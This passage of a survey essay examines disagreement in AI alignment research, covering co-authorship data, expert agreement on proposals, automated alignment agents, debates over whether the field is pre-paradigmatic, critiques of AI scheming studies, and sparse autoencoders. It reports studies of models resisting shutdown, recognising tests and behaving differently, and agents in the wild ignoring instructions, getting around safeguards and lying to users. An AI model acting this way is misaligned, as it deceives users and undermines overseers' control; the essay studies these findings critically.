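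The example shows that a conflict is possible, but not how large it is. Jha and colleagues leave open for future research how often methods that reduce hallucination also improve abilities useful for deception. If such methods hardly ever do, a researcher could hold any of the three ideals and still welcome the training.

One of the three objections they also answer is that a single concept of alignment covers everyone's concerns, and any remaining disagreement is about values. They first reply that no single ideal can include two aims if some interventions help one and damage the other. That argument goes too far, since a buyer can want a car that is both safe and cheap even though some changes make it safer but more expensive. Their second reply is stronger. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who ignore the possibility must mostly think it implausible, and that is a disagreement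 about facts.

It matters whether researchers disagree about facts or about aims, because a funder can diversify across agendas that rest on different views of the facts only if those agendas share a goal.

Another objection is that the ideals differ in theory but rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some work serves more than one ideal. Filtering training data, for example, may help prevent both social harms and a takeover, with little loss of the abilities that matter for task reliability. They reply that even independent testing, which looks like common ground, can go wrong if officials do not know which ideal they are testing for. An official worried about racial bias might commission a test of whether a model can copy itself. That would waste money, but a better-informed official could order both tests, so the example does not show that the ideals conflict in practice.

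The last objection is that claims about a divided field need data. Jha and colleagues answer that researchers must define the disagreements before they can count them. Their answer is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us how many people hold each ideal or whether they work together.

### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured one such division, between AI safety and AI ethics. They associate AI safety with technical control and catastrophic risk, while AI ethics concentrates on fairness, accountability and present harms. The two fields correspond roughly to takeover avoidance and social judiciousness.

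Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and otherwise as mixed. The two pure groups were almost equal, with 2,874 and 2,959 papers, and only 609 papers were mixed.

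They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. Overall, 83.1 per cent of the links joined people of the same kind, a measure called homophily. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 per cent.

From these percentages, we can infer that about 47 of every 100 co-authorship links join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross between the camps. About 83 therefore stay within a camp, compared with the 51 or so we would expect if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp. The excess, about 0.32 as a proportion of all links, is substantial but well below the 0.5 that two completely separate camps of equal size would score.

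However, the breakdown of those 100 links has no category for authors who have published in both areas, although they make up 51 per cent of the network. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left out these authors' links or to have assigned each author to one camp. Either way, the 83.1 per cent figure does not describe the people who do most to connect the two fields.

The abstract also reports that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics, but the detailed results are for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few authors with very many collaborators, and would appear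 however one divided the authors into camps.

Distance is better evidence of a gap between safety and ethics researchers, though the gap is modest. Chains of five links or fewer connect 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. But two ethics researchers are slightly less likely to be that close, at 15.0 per cent of pairs.

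Sorting papers by keyword adds uncertainty. In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords found 91 per cent of safety papers and 80 per cent of ethics papers, but with false-positive rates of 41 and 56 per cent. The language model removed many of the irrelevant papers, and its output closely matched the decisions of two human annotators, but the keywords still determined which camp a paper belonged to. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a study of biased hiring software that mentions validating its results could count as mixed. The lists also overlap, with "AI transparency" as a safety term and "transparency" as an ethics term.

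The study also leaves out preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, so it misses much alignment research. It cannot show whether safety and ethics are further apart than two ordinary specialties, such as computer vision and machine translation, because it compares the network only with randomised versions of itself.

Jha and colleagues use the result as evidence about citations, but it concerns co-authorship. People can use each other's findings without writing a paper together, and they can read each other closely while disagreeing about first principles, as researchers studying electricity did in the 1740s. It is therefore still unclear whether work accumulates across the two camps. Roytburg and Miller respond to the gap by calling for joint conference tracks and shared tests, while Jha and colleagues want separate pools of reviewers and consider plans to unify the literatures premature.

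### How often experts prefer the same proposal

Researchers who share an ideal may still disagree about which projects are worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* while building a benchmark to find out whether AI models can judge safety research. They had an AI model write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, then recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

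Baig and colleagues measured agreement by taking two proposals and checking whether a researcher preferred the same one as the researchers in the other discussion pair. Guessing would produce agreement 50 per cent of the time.

| Judgments | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
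| Strongly confident, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | Under 20 |
| Final benchmark | 77% | 85 |

The first four rows compare proposals written for the same question. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, most of them written for different questions, and includes only strongly confident judgments with a gap of at least two points. The 77 per cent therefore comes from cases that Baig and colleagues selected because experts were likely to agree. On the full set of proposals, the experts agreed barely more often than they would by chance, and talking to one colleague did not bring them closer to the others.

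Low agreement does not mean that each expert was guessing. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently recognises it with probability q. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If two researchers independently choose between two answers, and each is right with probability q, then 53 per cent agreement corresponds to a q of 0.62, and 77 per cent to 0.87. So each researcher's judgment could be noticeably better than chance even when their rate of agreement is close to chance. But the calculation assumes that there is a right answer, which may be part of what the researchers dispute.

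Transcripts of the discussions help separate confusion from real disagreement. In 37 per cent of disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, found it unclear, did not know of earlier work or was unsure how closely the proposal had to answer the question. In another 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21 per cent, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and the rest had other causes. More careful reading might remove about a third of the disagreements, but at least 44 per cent concerned the science or its value.

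The conditions of the experiment probably lowered agreement. One reader of *TASTE* estimated on LessWrong that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Several rounds of selection had also removed many of the obviously bad proposals. On the other hand, all ten researchers did empirical work and came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. A group that included theorists might well have agreed less. Without a similar exercise in another field, it is hard to say whether 53 per cent is unusual.

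AI models did worse than the experts on the final benchmark, scoring from about 41 to 60 per cent. The best of them, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' choice in 69 per cent of the 74 pairs written for different questions. Its overall score of 60 per cent implies that it matched them in only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to concentrate on this. A model that reliably picks the proposal the experts didn't choose is applying a different standard, which is easier to correct than having no standard.

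### When anyone can read the score

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported much better results on work that a computer can score. They chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Teams of five AI agents searched for ways to train each failure out of a small open model. Every attempt was limited to about 30 minutes on one chip.

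The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a model's score on a benchmark from 60 to 90 per cent closes 0.75 of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of three gaps scores 0.4, compared with 0.57 using an ordinary average. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents.

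The best methods reduced all ten failures, improved results on the hidden benchmarks and still worked on larger models. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods, and received 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, and the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

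The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and reported the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good the best method is. Even so, on three of the seven failures, none of the humans' ideas both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. People who had published on these failures often could not predict what would work.

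The agents did not perform better when they were given a human idea to start from, or when five agents were given different ideas. Their scores kept rising even though the range of methods they tried stayed the same or narrowed slightly. When every attempt gets a quick and trusted score, it may be enough to keep improving whatever works, and there is less need to protect approaches that look weak at first.

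The two studies do not establish that alignment researchers agree where success can be scored and disagree elsewhere, because one collected opinions about proposals and the other measured results. The physicists who wrote 500 papers about the 750 GeV excess might also have disagreed about which explanations deserved attention, but they all accepted the data of August 2016. *TASTE* does not test whether safety researchers would agree about a finished experiment.

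Rival groups must also accept a score before it can serve as a shared test. Someone who wants reliable chatbots may be satisfied when a small model stops lying on a benchmark, while someone who fears takeover may doubt that the result applies to a future system that understands the test. Jha and colleagues recommend calling such measures proxies, so that researchers can discuss separately whether a result is sound and whether it bears on the larger aim. Even within the automated study, training against a single benchmark did not improve performance elsewhere.

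The problem becomes more serious if AI systems do the research that nobody can score. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated work could persuade developers that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI agents doing it are not trying to sabotage anything. People would have to use their judgment to catch the agents' mistakes, and the experts in *TASTE* agreed least on questions of judgment.

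### What the consensus documents agree on

Large groups of experts have signed joint statements. The steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei contributed as individuals, along with staff from government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. Few documents on AI safety have contributors from such a wide range of competing companies.

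Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Casper and Mindermann say that 29 national governments back the report, and they cite its 2026 edition as finding that some AI systems can recognise tests and behave differently during them. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early precautions may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence may leave people unprotected. Researchers who disagree about takeover can all accept that description because it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

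The two documents share material and writers, so they do not independently confirm each other. The Singapore drafters took research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other lists of priorities, then revised them using participants' comments. Two of their three lead writers, Casper and Mindermann, had also helped write the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025.

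Casper and Mindermann note that the literature contains many definitions of alignment, some of them incompatible. A common one covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour, but scientists do not know what coherent goals or values current systems have, if any. The two write that most research therefore focuses in practice on making AI behave as intended. This working definition is closest to task reliability. Researchers who use it can collaborate without settling whether good behaviour in current systems is evidence about the goals of more capable ones, although systems that may resist control are a separate research area in the document.

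The contributors do agree on some of what works. They consider filtering training data one of the best available ways to make openly released models safer, and cite an experiment in which filtering made a model over ten times as resistant to relearning dangerous biology as methods applied after the main training did. They also think developers could have prevented some recent incidents with existing techniques. They agree even more firmly that attackers can consistently get around the safeguards of leading systems, and that current tests cannot show that a model lacks a given harmful ability.

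Most of these points concern misuse or present-day failures. The contributors list methods, such as debate, for supervising AI systems more capable than people, but warn that these methods might not scale to such systems. The methods could even add to the danger by helping developers build systems that people can no longer monitor. A supporter and a critic of debate could therefore both endorse more research on it, the supporter expecting debate to succeed and the critic expecting the research to expose its limits.

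The Singapore contributors mostly agree on questions that researchers should study, whereas the agreement among macroeconomists in 2008 included a claim about what a policy could achieve, namely that central banks can control inflation. The Singapore contributors did not all agree on how to rank their questions, which a funder with a limited budget has to decide.

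## The dispute over whether alignment is pre-paradigmatic

Researchers who disagree about what deserves funding often say that alignment is pre-paradigmatic. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to research on human-like failures such as deception, because that work still lacks theoretical foundations and standards of evaluation. Others who use the word believe that researchers are converging on the wrong problems, that their findings do not build on one another, or that a small community decides what counts as good work. Each complaint needs its own evidence. For example, a lack of agreement on which problems to study would not show that researchers are converging on the wrong ones.

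### A paradigm around the easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the theorist John Wentworth wrote that he had nearly given up hope that alignment would become paradigmatic and then progress much faster. He thought a paradigm was partly forming, but around easy problems rather than those most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compared most researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

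Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect. Suppose two graduates, Alice and Bob, enter the field. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when it could fool the sensors people rely on. She learns why the problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he stays. Funders keep paying him because they can easily see that he has results, though they can't easily see whether those results make anyone safer.

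A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems every year and 50 on easy ones. Each year, 20 per cent of those on hard problems continue, compared with 80 per cent of those on easy problems. The field eventually settles at about 63 people on hard problems and 250 on easy ones. Four fifths of researchers then work on easy problems, even though newcomers split equally and nobody decided that the easy problems mattered more.

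Wentworth thought companies select in a similar way. The head of a company racing to build powerful AI may consult two safety experts, one who thinks racing is incompatible with alignment and another whose views leave some room for racing. The company will tend to adopt the second expert's view, or a more convenient version of it. He also proposed a psychological cause, in which newcomers who glimpse the hardest part of a problem and see no way to begin turn to something easier, then find a reason afterwards. This is difficult to test because Wentworth expected such people to replace any refuted reason with another.

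The selection model is more convincing, but it does not show that the field is working on the wrong problems. Wentworth acknowledged that the model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. He assumed that they are mostly the wrong ones and referred readers elsewhere for the arguments.

One researcher who later reviewed the essay replied that much of what Wentworth criticised is sensible prioritisation, since people should prefer problems they can make progress on. Suppose solving a hard problem would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, but a researcher has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving it. Solving an easier problem would reduce the risk by 0.1 points, but the chance is 1 in 20. Working on the hard problem reduces the risk by an expected 0.001 points, and working on the easier one reduces it by 0.005, five times as much. But if solving the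 easier problem would do nothing about systems more capable than people, working on it has no value, however likely success is. Wentworth and the reviewer therefore disagree mainly about whether work on present systems will help with future ones.

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, pointed out that in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. On this view, the number of people working on hard problems matters more than their share of the field. In the invented example, the 250 people on easy problems don't harm the other 63 unless they compete for the same money and attention. This is less reassuring if the selection effect also removes the few who would eventually have succeeded. Alice may have been one of them, but a funder who sees no results after a few months can't tell whether she was.

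Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physicist with a doctorate, and to let them form a mostly separate community. He blamed existing recruitment through student clubs in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The critical reviewer thought he was wrong about the technical background of people in one leading training programme. A more sympathetic reviewer agreed with him about recruitment but thought people can also do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at one big problem. The separate community is the better part of the proposal, because it could protect unpopular approaches for a while, much as sparse communication does in Zollman's simulations.

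### Efforts that do not add up

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that alignment researchers do not "stack". If they did, four times as many skilled people would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Instead, each talented newcomer pursues a new direction. He saw almost no overlap between the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy. Assistants might double the speed of one of these leaders, but another leader would not join that leader's programme. Soares did not consider this a mistake, because he thought the range of possible approaches was enormous and few people had an intuition that could guide them through any part of it.

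In his simplest illustration, every approach would succeed after 30 years, so adding more approaches saves no time at all. He acknowledged that real approaches would take different lengths of time. Suppose that each one takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. The expected wait for the first success among n independent approaches is

10 + 40/(n + 1)

The expected wait for a first success is 30 years with one approach, 20 with three and 15 with seven. Adding more approaches never brings it below 10 years, whereas four people whose work added up perfectly would finish a 30-year job in seven and a half. Independent work therefore still has value as diversification, but the returns fall sharply as approaches are added. Even this benefit assumes that researchers would recognise the first success.

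A reply on LessWrong gave two counterexamples: mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, and scalable oversight, which includes debate. Several groups were working on each, and both areas had grown substantially. The reply added that if someone has pursued a direction for years without persuading anyone to join, the direction may be unproductive. It also suggested that researchers could solve part of the problem by deferring to each other more when they choose an agenda.

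The counterexamples show that people can share an agenda, but not that sharing it helps them finish sooner. Soares's claim is about time, which the number of groups in an area does not measure. But all five of his examples are people known for their own conceptual programmes, and the Shallow review's staff estimates suggest that such programmes are only part of the field, since far more people work on iterative alignment than on an agenda like Kosoy's. Soares's argument best fits the small theoretical agendas, which are also the most likely to be schools built around one person.

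One commenter on Soares's essay thought difficult new fields need 30 to 40 years to mature because the first generation of students mostly elaborates its teachers' ideas. The commenter could not think of a field that had matured faster. Genetics may be an exception. Only 18 years after Mendel's work resurfaced, Fisher published a theory that covered the evidence of both the Mendelians and the biometricians, and he had belonged to neither school.

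### Solving a problem that rivals recognise

Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thought that many people in the field had misunderstood Kuhn. Wentworth had advised researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field to put a lot of effort into explaining their ways of thinking to each other. Kwa objected that, in Kuhn's account, an approach wins by solving problems that the whole group already considers pressing, not by ideas spreading until everyone settles on an average of them. He advised researchers to find out which problems people in rival camps think are important, and then solve one of them with their own methods. He named the camps of Soares, Christiano, Dan Hendrycks, Jan Leike and David Bau as examples.

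The history of the older fields mostly supports Kwa's view. Franklin won followers by explaining the Leyden jar, and Fisher united genetics by explaining the biometricians' correlations. But reviewers from both schools dismissed Fisher's paper, so solving a rival school's problem may not persuade that school quickly.

A further difficulty is that some alignment problems concern systems nobody has built, and researchers disagree about how much they can learn from present models. The most optimistic believe that a method that works on a slightly weaker system will also work on a stronger one, so alignment can proceed like an ordinary experimental science. The most pessimistic believe that success on weaker systems is no evidence about stronger ones. An optimist could therefore sincerely announce a solution based on an experiment that a pessimist considers irrelevant. Kwa's advice is still useful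 for many narrower problems, such as showing that a lie detector works on models its designers have never seen, because rivals can accept the result without agreeing on what it implies for superintelligence.

### Discovery and engineering

Another LessWrong contributor thought the idea of a pre-paradigmatic science was overrated, and that the Apollo programme might be a better guide. Physicists try to discover how the world works, and without shared assumptions they can disagree completely about what would count as an explanation. Alignment researchers want to produce a particular thing, an AI system that is good for humanity, so the contributor argued that they agree much more about the goal and are confused mainly about how to reach it. The contributor also expected any future theory of artificial agents to resemble biology, with its many messy mechanisms, more than physics, with its few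 simple laws. Much of the work would then come after researchers understood the general picture. The contributor thought Kuhn's account fit interpretability better than alignment as a whole.

The comparison with Apollo helps because engineers regularly use several incompatible designs without anyone calling their field immature. But Apollo's engineers could calculate a spacecraft's path from accepted physics, and anyone could see whether the astronauts came home. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of how a trained network will behave in new conditions. They also don't fully agree about the goal, because they mean different things by alignment, as Jha and colleagues pointed out.

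Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, argue that a fully aligned end state is unreachable because AI models are probabilistic and have general uses, so nobody can list every use and output. This is a good objection to expecting a single moment of success, but a weaker one to research that aims for acceptable risk. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* makes the comparison with medicine, where trials cannot cover every kind of patient but still make claims about treatments more reliable.

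Adam Shimi suggested a way to organise the field without choosing one paradigm. He divided the work into three questions: what kind of AI systems people will build, what it would mean for them to be well behaved, and how to make them behave that way. Each question can have several competing answers, and any proposed solution assumes answers to the first two, whether or not its author states them. For example, the worry that a model will learn a goal its developers did not intend mostly makes sense if they produce the model through training.

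Shimi wanted readers to be able to place new work without knowing who wrote it. In complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, a trained reader can recognise the type of result and see how it fits the field. In alignment, Shimi usually had to rely on the author's name and a few keywords. This one reader's impression suggests that the field is made up of schools built around individual researchers.

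Shimi also warned against settling on a paradigm too early. Researchers might decide that one abstract idea, such as agency, is the key to everything, and spend decades on it. He noted that the first paradigm in a science is often badly suited to the questions that later generations consider fundamental. Researchers might also fix their definitions of AI and good behaviour now, and then make steady progress on the wrong problem. Several readers doubted that anyone was proposing either, and Shimi replied that he had met the view only in private conversation. Another reader remarked that his framework was a mild attempt to make alignment paradigmatic, and he largely agreed.

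Some recent statements sound more like engineering than a search for foundations. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an overview by a researcher who teaches a course on AI safety, says that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough for the higher stakes, and that developers still have not solved dishonesty, cheating on tasks or vulnerability to attack. It rejects the idea that alignment is missing one clever insight, and calls for repeated experiments on ways to turn more computing power into better behaviour. Its main good news is that models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers can use some models to monitor others. If that changed, it says, even measuring alignment would become difficult.

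Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, similarly considered most current language models fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. He adapted the essay from a document for colleagues at Anthropic. Both writers share part of Wentworth's concern, although much of the work they value is the kind he would place under the streetlight. Repeated experiments make sense as long as developers can see failures and survive them, and Wentworth's hard problems are largely those where they cannot do both.

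### A close community

The sociological complaint is that a small group of leaders and funders decides which work counts. Roytburg and Miller say effective altruism heavily influences the direction of AI safety. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online publication Transformer, reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with close ties to the movement, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups that work on transformative AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. The article also reports that closely connected donors pay for many of the programmes that train new researchers, and that people in the San Francisco Bay Area often have friends or partners at the organisations they study or fund.

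To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, legal and communications staff reviewed papers mostly for how they would look, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start.

Transformer concludes that research is concentrated in a few small clusters rather than spread widely. The Shallow review does not entirely support this, since the outputs it lists are spread as widely as if they were divided equally among about 42 agendas. But a single funder can support all 42, and if its judgement is wrong, the error may affect all of them. A long list of agendas therefore does not show that many people have independently decided what is worth trying. In biomedicine, Azoulay and colleagues found that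 after a star scientist died, fewer outsiders entered the field when the star's close collaborators controlled its funding, so concern about concentrated control of funding is reasonable even if everyone acts in good faith.

Members of the alignment community defend working with people they know and publishing outside peer review mainly on grounds of speed. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that it is much easier to work with someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science also has serious problems, including overworked reviewers who use chatbots to write their reviews. Most academics ignored alignment for years, so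 close ties among its researchers are unsurprising.

In Zollman's simulations, tightly linked groups were faster but less accurate. This suggests that the defence works when researchers are trying to improve a score they all trust. A close network is riskier when they have to decide whether an ambiguous experiment shows that a model is deceiving people, because a few colleagues' first impression can quickly spread to everyone.

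Checks from outside the network could reduce that risk, but they seem to be rare. In the pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. One person also did all the coding. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations.

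The Alignment Journal is trying to provide more outside review. *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies*, written by the journal's founders, describes the field's informal review as extremely fast but uneven, with deep expert attention only for the most popular work. The journal pays reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Its boards include Kosoy, Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who pursue quite different agendas, and academics such as the philosopher Seth Lazar. It opened for submissions in 2026, and an early list showed four papers under review, with three of nine reviewer places filled. Paying reviewers may help, but in such a small field it could be difficult to find enough qualified people who are not close colleagues of the author.

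### Lessons from ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, makes the most detailed case that closeness has damaged research. It compares studies of AI "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as a child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she reportedly signed "water bird". Francine Patterson, who called herself the mother of a gorilla named Koko, claimed that Koko knew over 1,000 signs. The psychologist Herbert Terrace began a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, but he recorded the interactions and counted the signs. He found that trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim with the answers. Nim's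 longest "sentence" had 16 signs and mostly repeated requests for an orange. Terrace published his negative results in 1979, and funders withdrew.

Summerfield and colleagues think the earlier researchers went wrong because they were attached to their animals and to an exciting hypothesis. Those researchers collected impressive anecdotes without working out how often such signs would occur by chance. They also had no clear theory of what would count as language, and did not test the more mundane explanation that apes sign until they get what they want.

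Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming. A researcher suggested and operated the hiring website in the famous story of GPT-4 deciding to hire a human worker and lying to him to pass a test that blocks bots. A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as hacks, which might just have been bad ones. In other experiments, researchers gave a model conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to allow itself to be shut down, and reported resistance to shutdown if it sometimes followed the first. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anybody. Summerfield and colleagues add that most of these papers come from a small set of overlapping authors who expect very powerful AI soon, which creates a risk of groupthink.

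Harry Mayne writes in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that the response was mixed. Some researchers thought the paper summarised doubts that many people already had, and others said privately that it missed the point. A co-author of four of the criticised papers publicly accepted much of the argument about anecdotes and controls, but defended using a single violation, without a control group, to refute a developer's claim that a model always follows its rules. This defence is correct, but a single violation does not show how often the model would break its rules in ordinary use.

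Gupta and colleagues later measured some of these problems. They took answers from models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and scored the same answers with different AI judges and slightly different thresholds. The share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also trained a model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and the judge still classed 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers as misaligned. A reported rate of 8 per cent after harmful training might therefore be due mostly to the unusual training material or the choice of judge.

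Supporters of higher standards of evidence accept that weak evidence can sometimes justify action. Showing that a model behaves deceptively in one setting can justify monitoring it, while a claim about why it does so needs experiments that change the suspected cause. Critics of higher standards reply that tobacco companies and others used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Separating what people should do from what they should claim to know answers much of that objection, although readers of alarming papers may not make the distinction.

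Summerfield and colleagues accept that the ape comparison breaks down in one respect, since AI systems are quickly becoming more capable and chimpanzees were not. Researchers can also now look for scheming outside the laboratory. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, accepted many of the criticisms and then searched more than 183,000 conversations that users had posted on X. They identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026, including cases where agents ignored direct instructions, got around safeguards or lied to users.

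The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. Greater public interest would therefore explain only part of the increase, though growing use of AI agents could explain more. The incidents are counterexamples to the objection that such behaviour appears only in contrived experiments. They are less useful for measuring how common it is, because people choose what to post and many of the incidents involved disobedience without concealment.

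The history of ape research is itself disputed. A letter in The New York Review of Books pointed out that Washoe's adopted son learned signs from her, and that chimpanzees in the same group signed to each other when no people were present. *Words matter*, a scholarly reply to Terrace, concludes that decades of research with various symbol systems count against the absolute claim that chimpanzees and bonobos cannot understand words. Terrace still held that Nim could not use words in conversation, according to Columbia News' *Project Nim Revisited*.

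If these critics are even partly right, the ape studies are also a warning to sceptics. The early researchers concluded too much from weak evidence, but funders may then have abandoned a whole line of work because of one influential study of one chimpanzee.

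## Interpretability: a shared programme that came into dispute

Interpretability research makes up about a quarter of the outputs in the Shallow review's 2025 list. Interpretability researchers have also had to decide how much of their work to give up after disappointing results. From 2023, many of them used the same theory of how networks store concepts and the same tool to extract those concepts. By late 2026, both the theory and the tool were in dispute, and some of the critics had helped establish them.

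### Three concepts in two neurons

Each neuron in an artificial neural network combines many numbers into one, its activation. Networks would be much easier to understand if every neuron stood for a single concept. But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in Inception v1, an image model, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

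The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many of them. Researchers treat each pattern as a direction in a space with one dimension for each neuron. In a July 2024 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Chris Olah described the assumption behind this, called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, concepts combine by addition, so the pattern for informal feedback is the pattern for feedback plus the pattern for an informal style. When a concept is more strongly present, the activity extends further in the same direction. Olah wrote that if the hypothesis failed, "it's back to the drawing board".

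Suppose a network has only two neurons but needs to represent cats, cars and boats. It can use three directions at equal angles, 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's activation changes for all three concepts, so nobody could interpret it on its own. We measure how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching number in the concept's direction and adding the results.

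| Concepts present | Activations | Score for cat | Score for car | Score for boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we treat negative scores as zero, a cat on its own gives the right answer. A cat and a car together give the right concepts at half strength. All three concepts together cancel out and look the same as an empty picture. The scheme therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 5 per cent of pictures, 99.3 per cent of pictures contain at most one concept and only one in 8,000 contains all three. If each appears independently in half the pictures, one in eight contains all three.

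In a real network, researchers do not know the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that they train to find them. It converts the activations x into a longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, most of which are zero, and then uses the list to rebuild the activations:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction that the SAE has learned, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. In a common version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

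|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the error in the copy, and the second is a penalty for using many directions at once. A larger λ gives shorter lists, which are easier to read, but a worse copy. In the example, an SAE with the three correct directions and the scores in the table would copy a cat perfectly, but would rebuild a cat and a car together as (0.25, 0.43), half of the original activity. Because of the penalty, an SAE tends to produce short lists even if the network does not organise its concepts this way.

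### Common tools and a common score

After its first results on a small language model, Anthropic said in a post about *Towards Monosemanticity* that the next obstacle was engineering rather than science. Other groups seemed to agree. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and doing further basic science on them.

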